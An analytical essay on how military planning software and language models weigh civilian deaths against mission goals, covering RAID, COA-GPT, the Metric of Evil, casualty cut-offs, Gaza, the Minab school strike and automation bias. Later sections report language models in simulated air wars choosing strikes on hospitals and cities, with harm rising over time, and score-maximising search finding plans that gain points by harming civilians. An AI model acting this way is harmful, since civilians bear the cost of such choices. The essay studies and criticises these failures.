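Many people don't want anyone to trade lives against other goods. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) asked participants to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a young boy or use the money for other hospital needs. Participants condemned him for choosing the other needs. Even when he saved the boy, they thought worse of him if he had taken a long time to decide. In another version, he had to choose which of two boys would get the transplant, and long deliberation then made him look better. Tetlock calls the choice between a life and money a taboo trade-off and the choice between two lives a tragic one.

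The experiments show that when one side is money, people object to the weighing itself and not only to its result. They don't show that the weighing is wrong, because the hospital's other needs could include equipment that saves several children, and the "taboo" choice would then be a tragic one between lives. They also don't show that the participants were irrational, since hesitating over a child's life may be a sign of bad character.

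Maclean gives a general reason why opinion surveys can't settle moral questions. If what is right depends only on what people prefer, then people asked what is right will either answer from a mistaken view of morality or guess what everyone else thinks. If it doesn't depend only on preferences, a majority can be wrong. Surveys can still reveal reasons that the analyst hadn't considered.

### Who may set a weight for other people

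The commander's weights, unlike a car buyer's, bind people who had no say in choosing them. DeWees and colleagues hold that ethical responsibility stays with a decision-maker as long as others can trace the trade-offs back to that person. Traceability identifies whom to blame, but it doesn't give the commander the right to decide.

Russell thinks a decision is legitimate when the people it affects accept it, or at least accept the process behind it, which they can do only if officials are open about its basis. Maclean worries that too much openness about exchange rates between lives and other goods would weaken the sense that life is sacred. Russell has the better case for weights imposed on other people, because people can't object to a weight they don't know about.

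But Russell also says that officials should act on the values of the people to whom they are responsible. In decisions about sewage sludge, these are mostly the people affected, but in war they usually aren't. The commander answers to a government that the town's residents didn't elect, and that government's voters bear little of the risk from Plan A. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argues that nobody should decide whether a risk is acceptable without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed to it. By that standard, the approval of the commander's own country isn't enough.

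Actual consent is too much to ask, since hardly anyone would agree to die so that a mission could finish sooner. Some philosophers therefore ask what people could reasonably accept. For T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Under Rawls's idea of public reason, citizens should justify important laws to each other with reasons that others can accept as free and equal people. Rawls meant this for citizens of one democracy, so applying it to foreign civilians takes a further argument. Under either idea, improving the unit's record is a bad reason for a rate of six minutes per death, but a resident could at least take seriously the reason that delay would let the hostages be killed.

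The commander can also ask whether she would use the same rate if the civilians were from her own country. If she wouldn't, she needs a justification for the difference that she could give to the people in the town. Some philosophers think governments may favour their own citizens when handing out aid, but it is much harder to defend giving less weight to killing foreigners than to killing citizens.

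People outside the chain of command, including doctors and aid workers who know the town, should be able to challenge the weight before anyone uses it. But if the weight were published, an enemy could place just enough civilians near a target to change the ranking. That risk would justify showing the weight only to a court or a parliamentary committee with the power to change it, but it wouldn't justify leaving the choice to whoever wrote the software.

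## Mission scores in military planning

Armed forces scored their operations long before software could recommend any. In the first years of the US war in Vietnam, the main measure of progress was the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported. Guernica's *Anything That Moves* calls the body count the military's scorecard and says the people running the war gave little thought to what it might mean for Vietnamese civilians. Civilian deaths had no negative weight in the count, and a unit could raise its total by killing a civilian and reporting the victim as an enemy fighter.

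An article on the defence website War on the Rocks argues that headquarters knew the limits of the body count and used several other measures, and that the worst inaccuracies and incentives arose in the field. This is a fair defence of the generals, but units in the field decided whom to shoot, so those incentives could still affect who was killed.

In October 1966, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, asked the CIA for a computer system that would measure progress in South Vietnam's countryside. Belcher describes the result, the Hamlet Evaluation System, in *Sensing, Territory, Population*. Every month, US military advisers rated security and development in each of the country's more than 11,000 hamlets, and computers turned the ratings into statistics and maps. Most advisers spoke little Vietnamese and depended on local officials and translators to learn about villagers' experiences.

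People who reported statistics also knew which numbers their superiors wanted. *The War in Numbers* names McNamara as one of the two officials who most conspicuously pressured them in the early 1960s. In October 1963, State Department analysts used the kind of statistics he trusted to show that the war was going badly. He was furious, and asked the secretary of state to make sure it didn't happen again. By December he was admitting that the analysts were right.

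The hamlet ratings had some value. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* later used them to study violence against civilians. In *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, Bithorn (2014) wanted a similar system for Afghanistan because the US measures there concentrated too much on enemy activity. Unlike the body count, the ratings covered things that mattered to villagers.

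### The RAID experiments

In 2005, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested whether software could advise a commander in battle as well as a human staff could. The test was part of the Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) programme, which ran from 2004 to 2008, according to *Kinetic and Cyber* (2015). *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports the programme's first two experiments.

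Human players fought simulated city battles that lasted about two hours. The blue side had five armoured vehicles and 18 teams of four soldiers, and the red side had 20 teams of three insurgents. Blue's missions included defending buildings, attacking a target and withdrawing to a meeting point. The same blue commander played each mission twice from the same starting positions, once with advice from four experienced staff and once with advice from RAID. Every 15 minutes the game paused, and the commander received predictions of the enemy's next moves and recommended moves for blue.

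To make the comparison fair, the experimenters separated the paired games by several days and varied which came first. They didn't tell the red players which kind of adviser they faced, and the players couldn't work it out. The main artificial feature was that both sides could see where all the forces were, as in chess.

Each game's score combined blue's progress towards its objective, the number of enemy killed, the avoidance of friendly losses and the avoidance of collateral casualties. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, blue averaged 75.5 points with RAID and 72.3 with the human staff, with a standard deviation of 10. Across both experiments, RAID won 11 of the 18 pairs.

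Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance at 81 per cent. A lead this large would therefore appear by luck about one time in five if the software were no better than the staff. Winning 11 of 18 pairs is also unremarkable, since a fair coin would land heads at least 11 times in 18 tosses about one time in four. The programme's goal at this stage was for RAID to match the staff, and the results are better evidence that it did so than that it outperformed them.

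But suppose the lead was real. What did blue do better? Ownby and Kott show the weighted measures in a diagram and plot the total scores, but they don't divide the lead of 3.2 points among the criteria. Any of these invented breakdowns would produce it:

| How blue might have gained 3.2 points | Progress | Collateral casualties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster, with the same casualties | +3.2 | 0 | +3.2 |
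| Slightly slower, with fewer casualties | −0.8 | +4.0 | +3.2 |
| Much faster, with more casualties | +9.2 | −6.0 | +3.2 |

An army might buy the software in the first two cases and refuse it in the third. The experimenters had the information to tell these cases apart, because they tracked the values during each game and could link changes to battlefield events. They planned new measurements for the next phase to find out why RAID did better.

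The weights were also tuned to each type of mission, and operational experts reviewed the values. Some tuning makes sense, because troops who arrive late to defend a building may find it already under attack, while a delay may matter less in a withdrawal. But it means a point can stand for two minutes of delay in one game and five in another, so an average over different missions is hard to interpret. The score also implies how many enemy deaths make up for one civilian death, a question that knowledge of urban combat can't settle.

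The blue commander also made trade-offs, occasionally leaving one of four buildings unprotected to defend the others better. The commander knew which building was at risk, but someone who reads only the score of 75.5 doesn't know what blue gave up.

RAID's clearest successes were in predictions that the experimenters could check. On average, its estimates of where enemy teams would go were off by half as much as the staff's. It also identified demoralised enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner. It detected four of the red side's nine feints and the staff detected three, which is too small a difference to mean much. These results are better evidence of the software's ability than the total score is, because they don't depend on anyone's weights.

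### Language models as planners

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024), who worked at the US Army's research laboratory, used a language model to write the plans. Their system, COA-GPT, used versions of GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. It took a description of the mission, terrain and forces, and gave an order to each friendly unit. They tested it in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, where 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the other side.

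A plan gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for each unit that retreated back over a bridge and for each friendly unit lost. The score therefore weighted a friendly unit the same as an enemy unit or a bridge crossing, and a tank the same as a scout. If a unit crossed a bridge and destroyed one enemy unit before the enemy destroyed it, the plan gained a net 10 points.

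The score had no term for civilians, time, or seizing the objective, even though seizing it was the purpose of the mission. These omissions are understandable in a video game test, but in a real town the score would be the same no matter how many residents died.

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. Without human feedback, the version that used only text had a higher average score than all the earlier AI methods, but it lost more friendly units than they did and destroyed about as many enemy units. Under the scoring rule, its lead must have come from more bridge crossings or fewer retreats over the bridges. A commander might well prefer a plan with fewer crossings and fewer dead soldiers, even though it scores lower.

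Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the extra losses arose because COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start, while the other methods could adjust during the battle. A human expert, who could also adjust, lost the fewest units, destroyed the most enemy units and scored slightly higher than the best version of COA-GPT. Readers can compare these losses because Goecks and Waytowich published them for both sides next to the total score, which Ownby and Kott had not done.

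COA-GPT's prompt contains another trade-off. It requires an acceptable plan to "balance cost and risk with advantage gained", but doesn't specify how much risk a given advantage justifies. The language model's training determines this rate, so nobody can look it up in a table of weights. Analysts could estimate it by giving the model pairs of plans and recording which it chooses, as they would with a commander, but they would have to repeat this whenever someone changed the model or the prompt.

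Park and colleagues give no weights for the three criteria in their 2026 planning system, and they don't say whether one of them, estimated damage, includes harm to civilians. Early on, the system maps the area and includes hospitals and cultural sites as factors that could influence the operation. This doesn't guarantee that the score accounts for damage to them, because a planner can treat a hospital as an obstacle without counting its destruction as a harm.

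Park and colleagues also suggest training the system's wargame model on plans that officers chose as best in tactical discussions, together with doctrine and data from past battles. A model trained this way could learn how those officers weigh one goal against another without anyone writing it down. The system is supposed to explain its predictions and show in which phase of the operation a plan gains or loses its advantage. This would help a commander who doubts a prediction, but one who disagrees with the trade-offs would also need to see what each plan gives up.

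### The metric of evil

A project that the US Army funded at the University of Alabama in Huntsville tried to give ethics a score of its own. Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, describe the result, which its designers called the Metric of Evil. It compares two military actions and reports which is the lesser evil, where evil means harm that people intend or could anticipate. The formula is

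E = Σ wᵢ × nᵢᴰ × mᵢᶠ

Here nᵢ is the amount of harm i, such as the number of civilians killed, and wᵢ is its weight. The number mᵢ depends on whether the harm is intended, merely anticipated or neither. The exponent F sets how much intention matters, and D sets how quickly the evil grows with the amount of harm. Ten deaths count as ten times as evil as one if D is 1, but only about three times as evil if D is 0.5.

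The designers listed 27 kinds of harm, from deaths to broken treaties. They asked 35 experts, 20 of them from the army and the rest academics or religious professionals, to compare actions from four historical cases. Then they adjusted the weights and exponents until the formula agreed with the experts as often as possible. They did this once with every weight kept above zero, and once with weights allowed to fall to zero, which fitted better. Some of the weights were:

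| Harm | All weights above zero (D = 0.85) | Zero allowed (D = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian killed | 30% | 90% |
| Civilian wounded | 8% | 0% |
| Civilian captured or missing | 2% | 7% |
| Friendly soldier killed | 2% | 0% |
| Enemy soldier killed | 2% | 0% |
| Enemy soldier captured or missing | 1% | 3% |
| National promise broken | 4% | 0% |

Reed and Jones emphasise the 90 per cent weight on civilian deaths, which suggests that the experts cared about little else. But the same column gives no weight to wounding a civilian and some weight to capturing an enemy soldier. The first column treats one broken national promise as twice as bad as the death of one friendly soldier. It is hard to believe that the experts would have agreed to either comparison if someone had asked them directly.

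The exponent makes the second column even stranger, because each additional death adds less evil than the one before. With the same degree of intention, the first civilian death counts as much as the capture of 900 enemy soldiers, because 0.9 × √1 equals 0.03 × √900. But if an action already kills 100 civilians, the next death adds only 0.9 × (√101 − √100), or about 0.045, which is about the same as capturing two enemy soldiers. A commander who relied on this metric would have a strong reason to avoid the first death but almost no reason to avoid the hundred-and-first.

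Reed and Jones warn that four cases and 35 people can't support strong generalisations. With 27 weights to adjust, quite different sets of weights would probably have fitted the answers nearly as well. Their deeper doubts are that the metric only compares actions, so the one that scores better may still be wrong, that its results come without reasons, and that it leaves out context that is hard to quantify, such as the political situation. Reed and Jones had found that users of other decision software tend to treat a simple green or red display as certain, and they feared that someone who trusted the metric blindly could use it to justify completely immoral actions. The designers declined to call the metric suitable for practical use.

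### From harms to principles

The successor replaced counts of harm with violations of principles. Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016), in *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, compare plans A and B with the formula

ΔV = Σ wⱼ × (v(B)ⱼ − v(A)ⱼ)

where v is how far a plan violates principle j. A positive total means that Plan B is the worse violator, so the model should suggest Plan A. (The article prints this rule the other way round, presumably by mistake.) The fitted weights were 1.00 for not harming civilians, 0.65 for military necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and zero for having a reasonable prospect of success.

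Even the list of principles came from a composite score. Reed and colleagues took candidates from two military sources, each with a weight of 2, and two general or medical sources, each with a weight of 1, and kept each principle that scored at least 4 out of 6. They left out the principle of not harming combatants because it scored 2.

The model's weights were fitted to six scenarios, each forcing a choice between violating one principle and violating another. In one, a country can retake a village with a ground assault that causes about 700 civilian and 65 military casualties, or bomb a base across the border, causing about 5,000 military casualties and no civilian ones. The assault violates the principle of not harming civilians and the air strike violates proportionality, so the model ranks the air strike higher. It would still do so if the assault caused seven civilian casualties instead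 of 700, unless the user entered a smaller violation. The model has no rule for converting casualties into degrees of violation, so the user has to make that judgment.

Reed and colleagues compared the model's answers with those of 86 military and humanities experts. Their statistic converts into these percentages of matching answers:

| Who or what answered | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
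| New model, fitted weights | 47% |
| Metric of Evil, refitted | 38% |
| Other experts | 37% |
| Non-experts | 37% |
| Random answers | 36% |
| New model, civilians only | 31% |
| New model, equal weights | 18% |

The experts agreed with each other hardly more often than with random answers. Reed and colleagues stress that the fitted model agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with each other, but a model can do this by picking the most popular answer. If 60 per cent of a group prefer one plan, a model that always picks that plan agrees with 60 per cent of them, while the average member agrees with fewer. The fitted model was good at finding the popular answer on the same six scenarios that had set its weights, which doesn't make it a better judge of right and wrong than the experts.

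Equal weights came last because they produced a tie in every scenario, and few experts thought the plans were equally good. The ties occurred because each plan violated one principle. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about the exact weights. If each violation counts as 1, weights of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0 give the same six answers as 1, 0.65, 0.25 and 0. The experts' answers support an order of importance, but they don't justify using 0.65 and 0.25 to calculate how much of one violation offsets another.

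Reed and colleagues also refitted the Metric of Evil to the new scenarios. This gave civilian casualties a weight of 51 per cent and the destruction of the country's own utilities about 40 per cent. The earlier figure of 90 per cent for civilian casualties had therefore depended heavily on which cases the experts saw. They doubt that one set of weights can suit every situation, and worry that someone could manipulate the weights to justify a questionable plan.

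Neither model covers military effectiveness, which Reed and colleagues leave for the commander to consider. This keeps the ethical score visible instead of combining it into a total. But software that has to rank plans by itself needs a single order, so somebody would have to add the ethical score to the mission score with another weight. Akay and colleagues' entropy method is one attempt at this, and it bases the weight of ethics on the variance of the data.

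### When software searches for the highest score

Reed and Jones mention that a commander could use the Metric of Evil with a search algorithm to look for an "optimal" ethical decision, though they advise caution. When a staff proposes three plans, experienced people have already discarded the ones they found absurd or repugnant, but software that generates thousands of plans may have only the score to rule such plans out.

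Suppose a commander thinks one expected death is worth 8.1 minutes, but the software uses 7.9, an error of about 2.5 per cent. If the only choices are the original Plans A and B, the error doesn't matter because Plan A scores better at both rates. But suppose the software can search through plans with zero to seven expected deaths, where a plan with D expected deaths takes 60 − 8D minutes. Each extra death saves eight minutes, which is worthwhile at the software's rate but not at the commander's, so the software picks the plan with seven expected deaths when she would pick the one with none.

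| Minutes per death | Best plan | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | 0 deaths | 60 min |
| 7.9 | 7 deaths | 4 min |

A tiny error in the weight has moved the recommendation from one extreme to the other. Yet if the commander counts every death as 8.1 minutes, she loses only 0.7 minutes by following it. The seven deaths count as 56.7 minutes, which with the 4 minutes of the mission makes 60.7, compared with 60 for the plan without deaths. In general, her loss can't exceed the error in the weight multiplied by the difference in deaths between the two plans, here 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 minutes.

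So a slightly wrong weight does little harm if the rest of the formula is right, but the rest is rarely right for plans so different from the ones people had in mind. The commander probably chose 8.1 minutes with missions of one or two deaths in mind. Perhaps she would count each death after the third as 20 minutes, but nobody asked her. If so, the plan with seven deaths is as bad to her as 108 minutes, and the software has made a terrible recommendation. The same straight-line score might have worked well for years on plans that her staff wrote.

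A missing criterion is more dangerous than a wrongly weighted one, because the error is then the criterion's whole weight and the search for a high score can make the harm as large as the simulation allows. One of the methods that Goecks and Waytowich compared with COA-GPT had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. It lost fewer friendly units than COA-GPT did, so intensive training on a crude score can still keep losses low if the score penalises them, as this one did. But training on this score would not teach software to spare civilians, and 112,000 battles would provide many chances to find a plan that gains points by harming them.

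Searching also magnifies errors in the predictions. Suppose all the plans would cause the same number of deaths, and the estimates are typically off by about one death in either direction. On average, the lower of two estimates will be about 0.6 deaths too low, and the lowest of 1,000 will be about 3.2 too low (assuming independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one). The plan at the top of a long list is therefore likely to cause more deaths than estimated, even when the weights are perfect.

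An extreme recommendation can at least alert a commander that the score doesn't match her values, but only if she sees the seven deaths and the four minutes. If the screen shows only that the plan scored highest out of thousands, she may take that as a reason to trust it.

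## Civilian-casualty limits and the proportionality rule

Armed forces must follow the proportionality rule when they plan attacks, whether or not they use a score. The rule, set out in Additional Protocol I (a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions), prohibits attacks if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property. The US and Israel haven't ratified the Protocol, but both accept a proportionality rule as part of customary law.

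A planner has to apply two other rules first. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military targets. The rule of precaution requires planners to take all feasible steps to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. In the two-plan example, if the 25 minutes that Plan A saves have no military value, the precaution rule requires the commander to choose Plan B, even if Plan A has the higher score. If the minutes do have military value, she still has to ask whether four deaths would be excessive relative to the mission's expected military gain.

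### Why many lawyers reject a formula

The Protocol doesn't define "excessive", and military advantage has no unit of measurement. Destroying a bridge may be decisive the day before an enemy division needs to cross it and nearly pointless the day after, so nobody can set the value of destroying it in advance. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol gives commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement" and relies on their common sense and good faith. The usual standard is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time.

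A composite score can't determine whether a plan is legal. If every plan would cause excessive civilian harm, even the one with the highest score is illegal.

In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, argues that when officers rely on software, legal reasoning could turn into optimisation for speed without anyone noticing. She also denies that such software is neutral, since its developers have to decide what a threat looks like. For example, software that identifies threats by how people walk may flag a disabled civilian because nobody in its training data moved that way.

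The case for stating trade-offs is that nobody can review a judgment that leaves no record. Suppose a commander approves a strike on a mortar that is expected to kill 12 civilians, and a month later refuses a strike on an identical mortar that is expected to kill five. She may have had a good reason, perhaps because the first mortar was firing into a crowded town. If she wrote down the expected harm and her reason each time, a lawyer could check whether the two decisions were consistent. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) similarly argues that language models' targeting tendencies should be "visible and contestable" before an army relies on them.

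These positions conflict less than they seem to. The lawyers mainly object to using a fixed rate to decide cases in advance. A rule of ten civilians per mortar would be easy to audit, but it would also permit ten deaths to destroy a mortar that had run out of ammunition. Requiring a written estimate and reason for each strike avoids this problem. The lawyers' stronger objection is that people may start to treat any number as an allowance. Critics make this complaint about the casualty limits the US has used.

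### How planners estimate civilian casualties

Planners predict the civilian harm from a strike by a procedure called collateral damage estimation. The details vary, but the US version works roughly like this:

1. Analysts confirm that the target is a military one and list the civilian buildings that the blast could reach.
2. They check whether a smaller weapon, a different fuse or another angle of attack would spare those buildings.
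3. If not, they estimate the casualties from the size of each building, the number of people likely to be inside at that hour, and the share of them that the weapon would probably harm.
4. They compare the total with a limit called the noncombatant casualty cut-off value.
5. If the total is within the limit, the commander in charge may decide. If it is higher, the request goes to someone more senior.

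Suppose a block of flats near the target has 2,000 square metres of floor space, with four people per 100 square metres at night. That makes 80 people, and if the weapon would harm a quarter of them, the estimate is 20 casualties. In the afternoon, with 1.5 people per 100 square metres, the estimate is 7.5. If the cut-off is 10, the commander can approve the afternoon strike but has to refer the night one.

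The density is a typical figure, so the result is less precise than it looks. If families who fled another district have moved into the flats, the true number of residents could be double. The US tools also often leave out secondary explosions and slower effects, such as deaths in a hospital that loses power. The estimate of a plan's expected deaths can therefore be too low even before anyone weights it.

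### What a cut-off decides

Senior commanders and political leaders set the cut-off for a campaign as part of its rules of engagement, which are usually classified. Drinkall cites two examples that the lawyer Gregory McNeal found in leaked documents and testimony. Both are from before 2011, when some accounts say the practice began. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike with 30 expected civilian deaths counted as high-collateral and needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the figure for urban strikes was reportedly 35.

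In the later campaign against Islamic State, the cut-off varied with the type of target and the density of the surrounding area. Some US cut-offs have been zero, so any expected civilian death required senior approval. Drinkall warns against treating such differences as changes in moral principle, because the numbers depend on the place, the period and the mission. The Pentagon had dropped cut-off values from its doctrine by 2018.

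A cut-off determines who must approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. With a cut-off of 30, a local commander could approve a strike with 29 expected civilian deaths without asking anyone. If the target were a single sentry, the strike would almost certainly be illegal. A strike with 40 expected civilian deaths might be legal if it prevented an attack on thousands of people, but it would need approval from Washington. The military lawyer Geoffrey Corn defends cut-offs, arguing that armies meant them only to send difficult decisions to senior people.

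Critics reply that the number still affects how commanders think. A commander who knows that the limit is 30 may see 20 civilian deaths as moderate, even though the law requires her to avoid all of them if she feasibly can. Psychologists call this anchoring. In a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. A commander has much more reason to rely on a cut-off from headquarters than these people had to rely on the wheel.

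A cut-off also gives planners an incentive to lower their estimates. If approval from the capital takes two hours, a planner with an estimate of 31 can save that time by finding a reason to make it 30. If the senior official agrees to the strike, exceeding the cut-off only delays it, whereas the shadow price of a ceiling can rise without limit. The cut-off also applies to each strike separately, so ten strikes with 29 expected deaths each could kill 290 people without senior approval.

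### Gaza

The Israeli military has confirmed that it uses an AI system called the Gospel to suggest targets in Gaza faster, and says that people approve the targets. The most serious claims about its use of AI there come from unnamed officers, and the military denies several of them.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine *+972* that a system called Lavender had rated Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. The six intelligence officers he interviewed said it marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. They said that the army knew about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. They also said that early in the war the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior Hamas fighter, and more than 100 to kill a senior commander.

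The military replied that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists and that it assesses the expected advantage and harm for each target individually. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In December 2024, the *New York Times* reported that an order on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians per strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after that day's Hamas attack, but said its forces had followed the law.

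If the officers' account is accurate, the rating from 1 to 100 was a prediction. But choosing the rating above which a person becomes a target is a value judgment, because a lower threshold leads to strikes on more militants and also kills more people who aren't militants. The reported casualty limits are value judgments too, because they allowed at least five times as many civilian deaths to kill a senior commander as to kill a junior fighter. However, these are limits, not weights, and the officers didn't describe software that combined civilian deaths and military advantage into one score.

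### Iran and the Minab school

US forces used AI in the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The US struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Maven grew out of a Pentagon project to analyse drone video. Google worked on it until 2018, and the data company Palantir then took over. Defense One (2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude is part of Maven at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East.

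Officials' references to "top-priority" targets don't show that Maven uses a weighted score. An officer could set the order by hand, or the software could follow a fixed list of target types.

On the first morning of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

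President Trump claimed that the US wasn't responsible. But The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two US officials who said that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the US responsible. KEYT reported that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and its sources attributed the strike at least partly to outdated intelligence about the site. By June, the US had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would not publish the investigators' report until after the November midterm elections, and it seems not to have been released since.

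A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed a war crime at Minab. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's finding of "an indiscriminate attack" and adds that the mission thought US forces had aimed at the school building rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (Ynet, 2026) reports that the mission considered the US reckless. These findings are compatible with the outdated-intelligence account if US forces aimed at the building without properly checking what it was.

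US investigators examined whether AI contributed to the strike, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, which adds that Claude helps to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people working from old data. Public information showed a school there, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who didn't compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military. This is the best available account, but it comes from unnamed sources, and the official findings could change it. The software could still have contributed, because a system that condenses hours or days of planning into minutes may leave less time to compare satellite images.

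If the planners believed that the school was part of the base, their estimate of civilian deaths would have left out the pupils. Neither a larger weight on civilian deaths nor a casualty cut-off would have helped, because both would have been applied to an estimate that counted no pupils. On this account, the planners failed at distinction and precaution, which they have to get right before they assess proportionality.

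Supporters of AI targeting say that it will reduce such errors. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after the US introduced it, with no evidence that AI had reduced harm. This undermines the supporters' claim, but it is weaker evidence that Maven increased harm, because the US also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and civilian harm might have risen anyway.

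### Who is left to check

In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian harm, with a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and specialists in its regional commands. The programme lost most of its staff before the Iran campaign. ProPublica reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a priority and that the civilian-protection mission was dissolved. Bryant, a former targeting specialist and one of the mission's senior advisers, was forced out in spring 2025.

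In a WHYY broadcast, a US official said the cuts removed 90 per cent of the Pentagon's civilian-casualty office and two-thirds of the staff for this work at the Middle East command. Hegseth said in the same broadcast that no nation in history had tried so hard to avoid civilian casualties. The public record doesn't show whether a full staff would have caught the error at Minab. But comparing a target file with recent images takes people and time, and the US was cutting staff while software increased the number of targets.

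### Do recommendations change a commander's judgment?

Armies usually answer concerns about AI targeting by pointing out that a person makes the decision, which protects civilians only if that person sometimes rejects the software's advice. Greipl describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, as well documented and thinks that time pressure makes it worse.

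Robinette and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot during a staged fire alarm. All 26 participants did, although the robot had just guided half of them badly. The sample was small, and people who smell smoke may follow anything that appears to lead to an exit.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran a much larger test in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introduction to a system could make officers trust it more than they should. However, the participants were members of the public, and their task had a correct answer, unlike deciding whether 20 deaths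 are excessive.

People may also lose skills they stop using. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had become used to AI help in looking for precancerous growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22 per cent of patients, down from 28 per cent before it was introduced. The fall is large enough to take seriously, although the patients before and after may have differed.

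None of these experiments tested commanders weighing civilian deaths. The results make it likely that a recommendation would influence a commander, but they don't show by how much. An army could measure this by comparing officers' decisions on the same cases with and without a recommendation, including cases where the recommendation is deliberately wrong.

### Language models in simulated command

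If officers do tend to accept recommendations, it matters what the software recommends. Drinkall tested this with the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since surpassed. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in an air war for 14 turns. Each country could take three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Each model played 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

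Five of the strikes were on military targets, five on "dual-use" ones such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian ones. The law has no dual-use category. A bridge is either a military target or it isn't, though deciding which takes careful judgment. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian strike an expected number of deaths, based on the average of three real attacks. The numbers ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city, with 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital.

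| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same average, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

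All three models chose more harmful strikes later in the war. The region made little difference to strikes on civilian targets. Llama averaged 28.4 deaths per strike over whole simulations, and Gemini averaged 17.6. Drinkall measured the worst case by averaging the death tolls of the deadliest strike in each simulation. Llama was significantly worse than GPT-4o on both measures, but its differences from Gemini were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

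The average number of deaths per strike can fall even as total deaths rise. A model that bombs one hospital has an average of 210 deaths per strike. If it also bombs nine bridges, 45 more people die, but the average falls to 25.5. Multiplying the average by the number of strikes gives a better idea of the total harm, roughly 590 deaths per simulation for Llama and 280 for Gemini. The worst-case measure gives a simulation with ten hospital strikes the same result as a simulation with one.

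The benchmark also doesn't test proportionality. It counts no expected deaths from strikes on military targets, so bombing an airbase beside a crowded town adds nothing to either measure of harm. It also has no measure of military advantage to compare with the deaths. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and no human officers played the same scenarios. Drinkall presents the casualty figures only as a way to compare models.

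Drinkall publishes civilian strikes, dual-use strikes, average harm and worst-case harm separately, whereas the RAID experiments reported one total. An army choosing between these models can therefore see that Llama attacked civilian targets almost four times as often as Gemini. If Drinkall had added the civilian and dual-use strikes, Llama's total would have been only a third higher than Gemini's.

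## How AI safety leaderboards combine their tests

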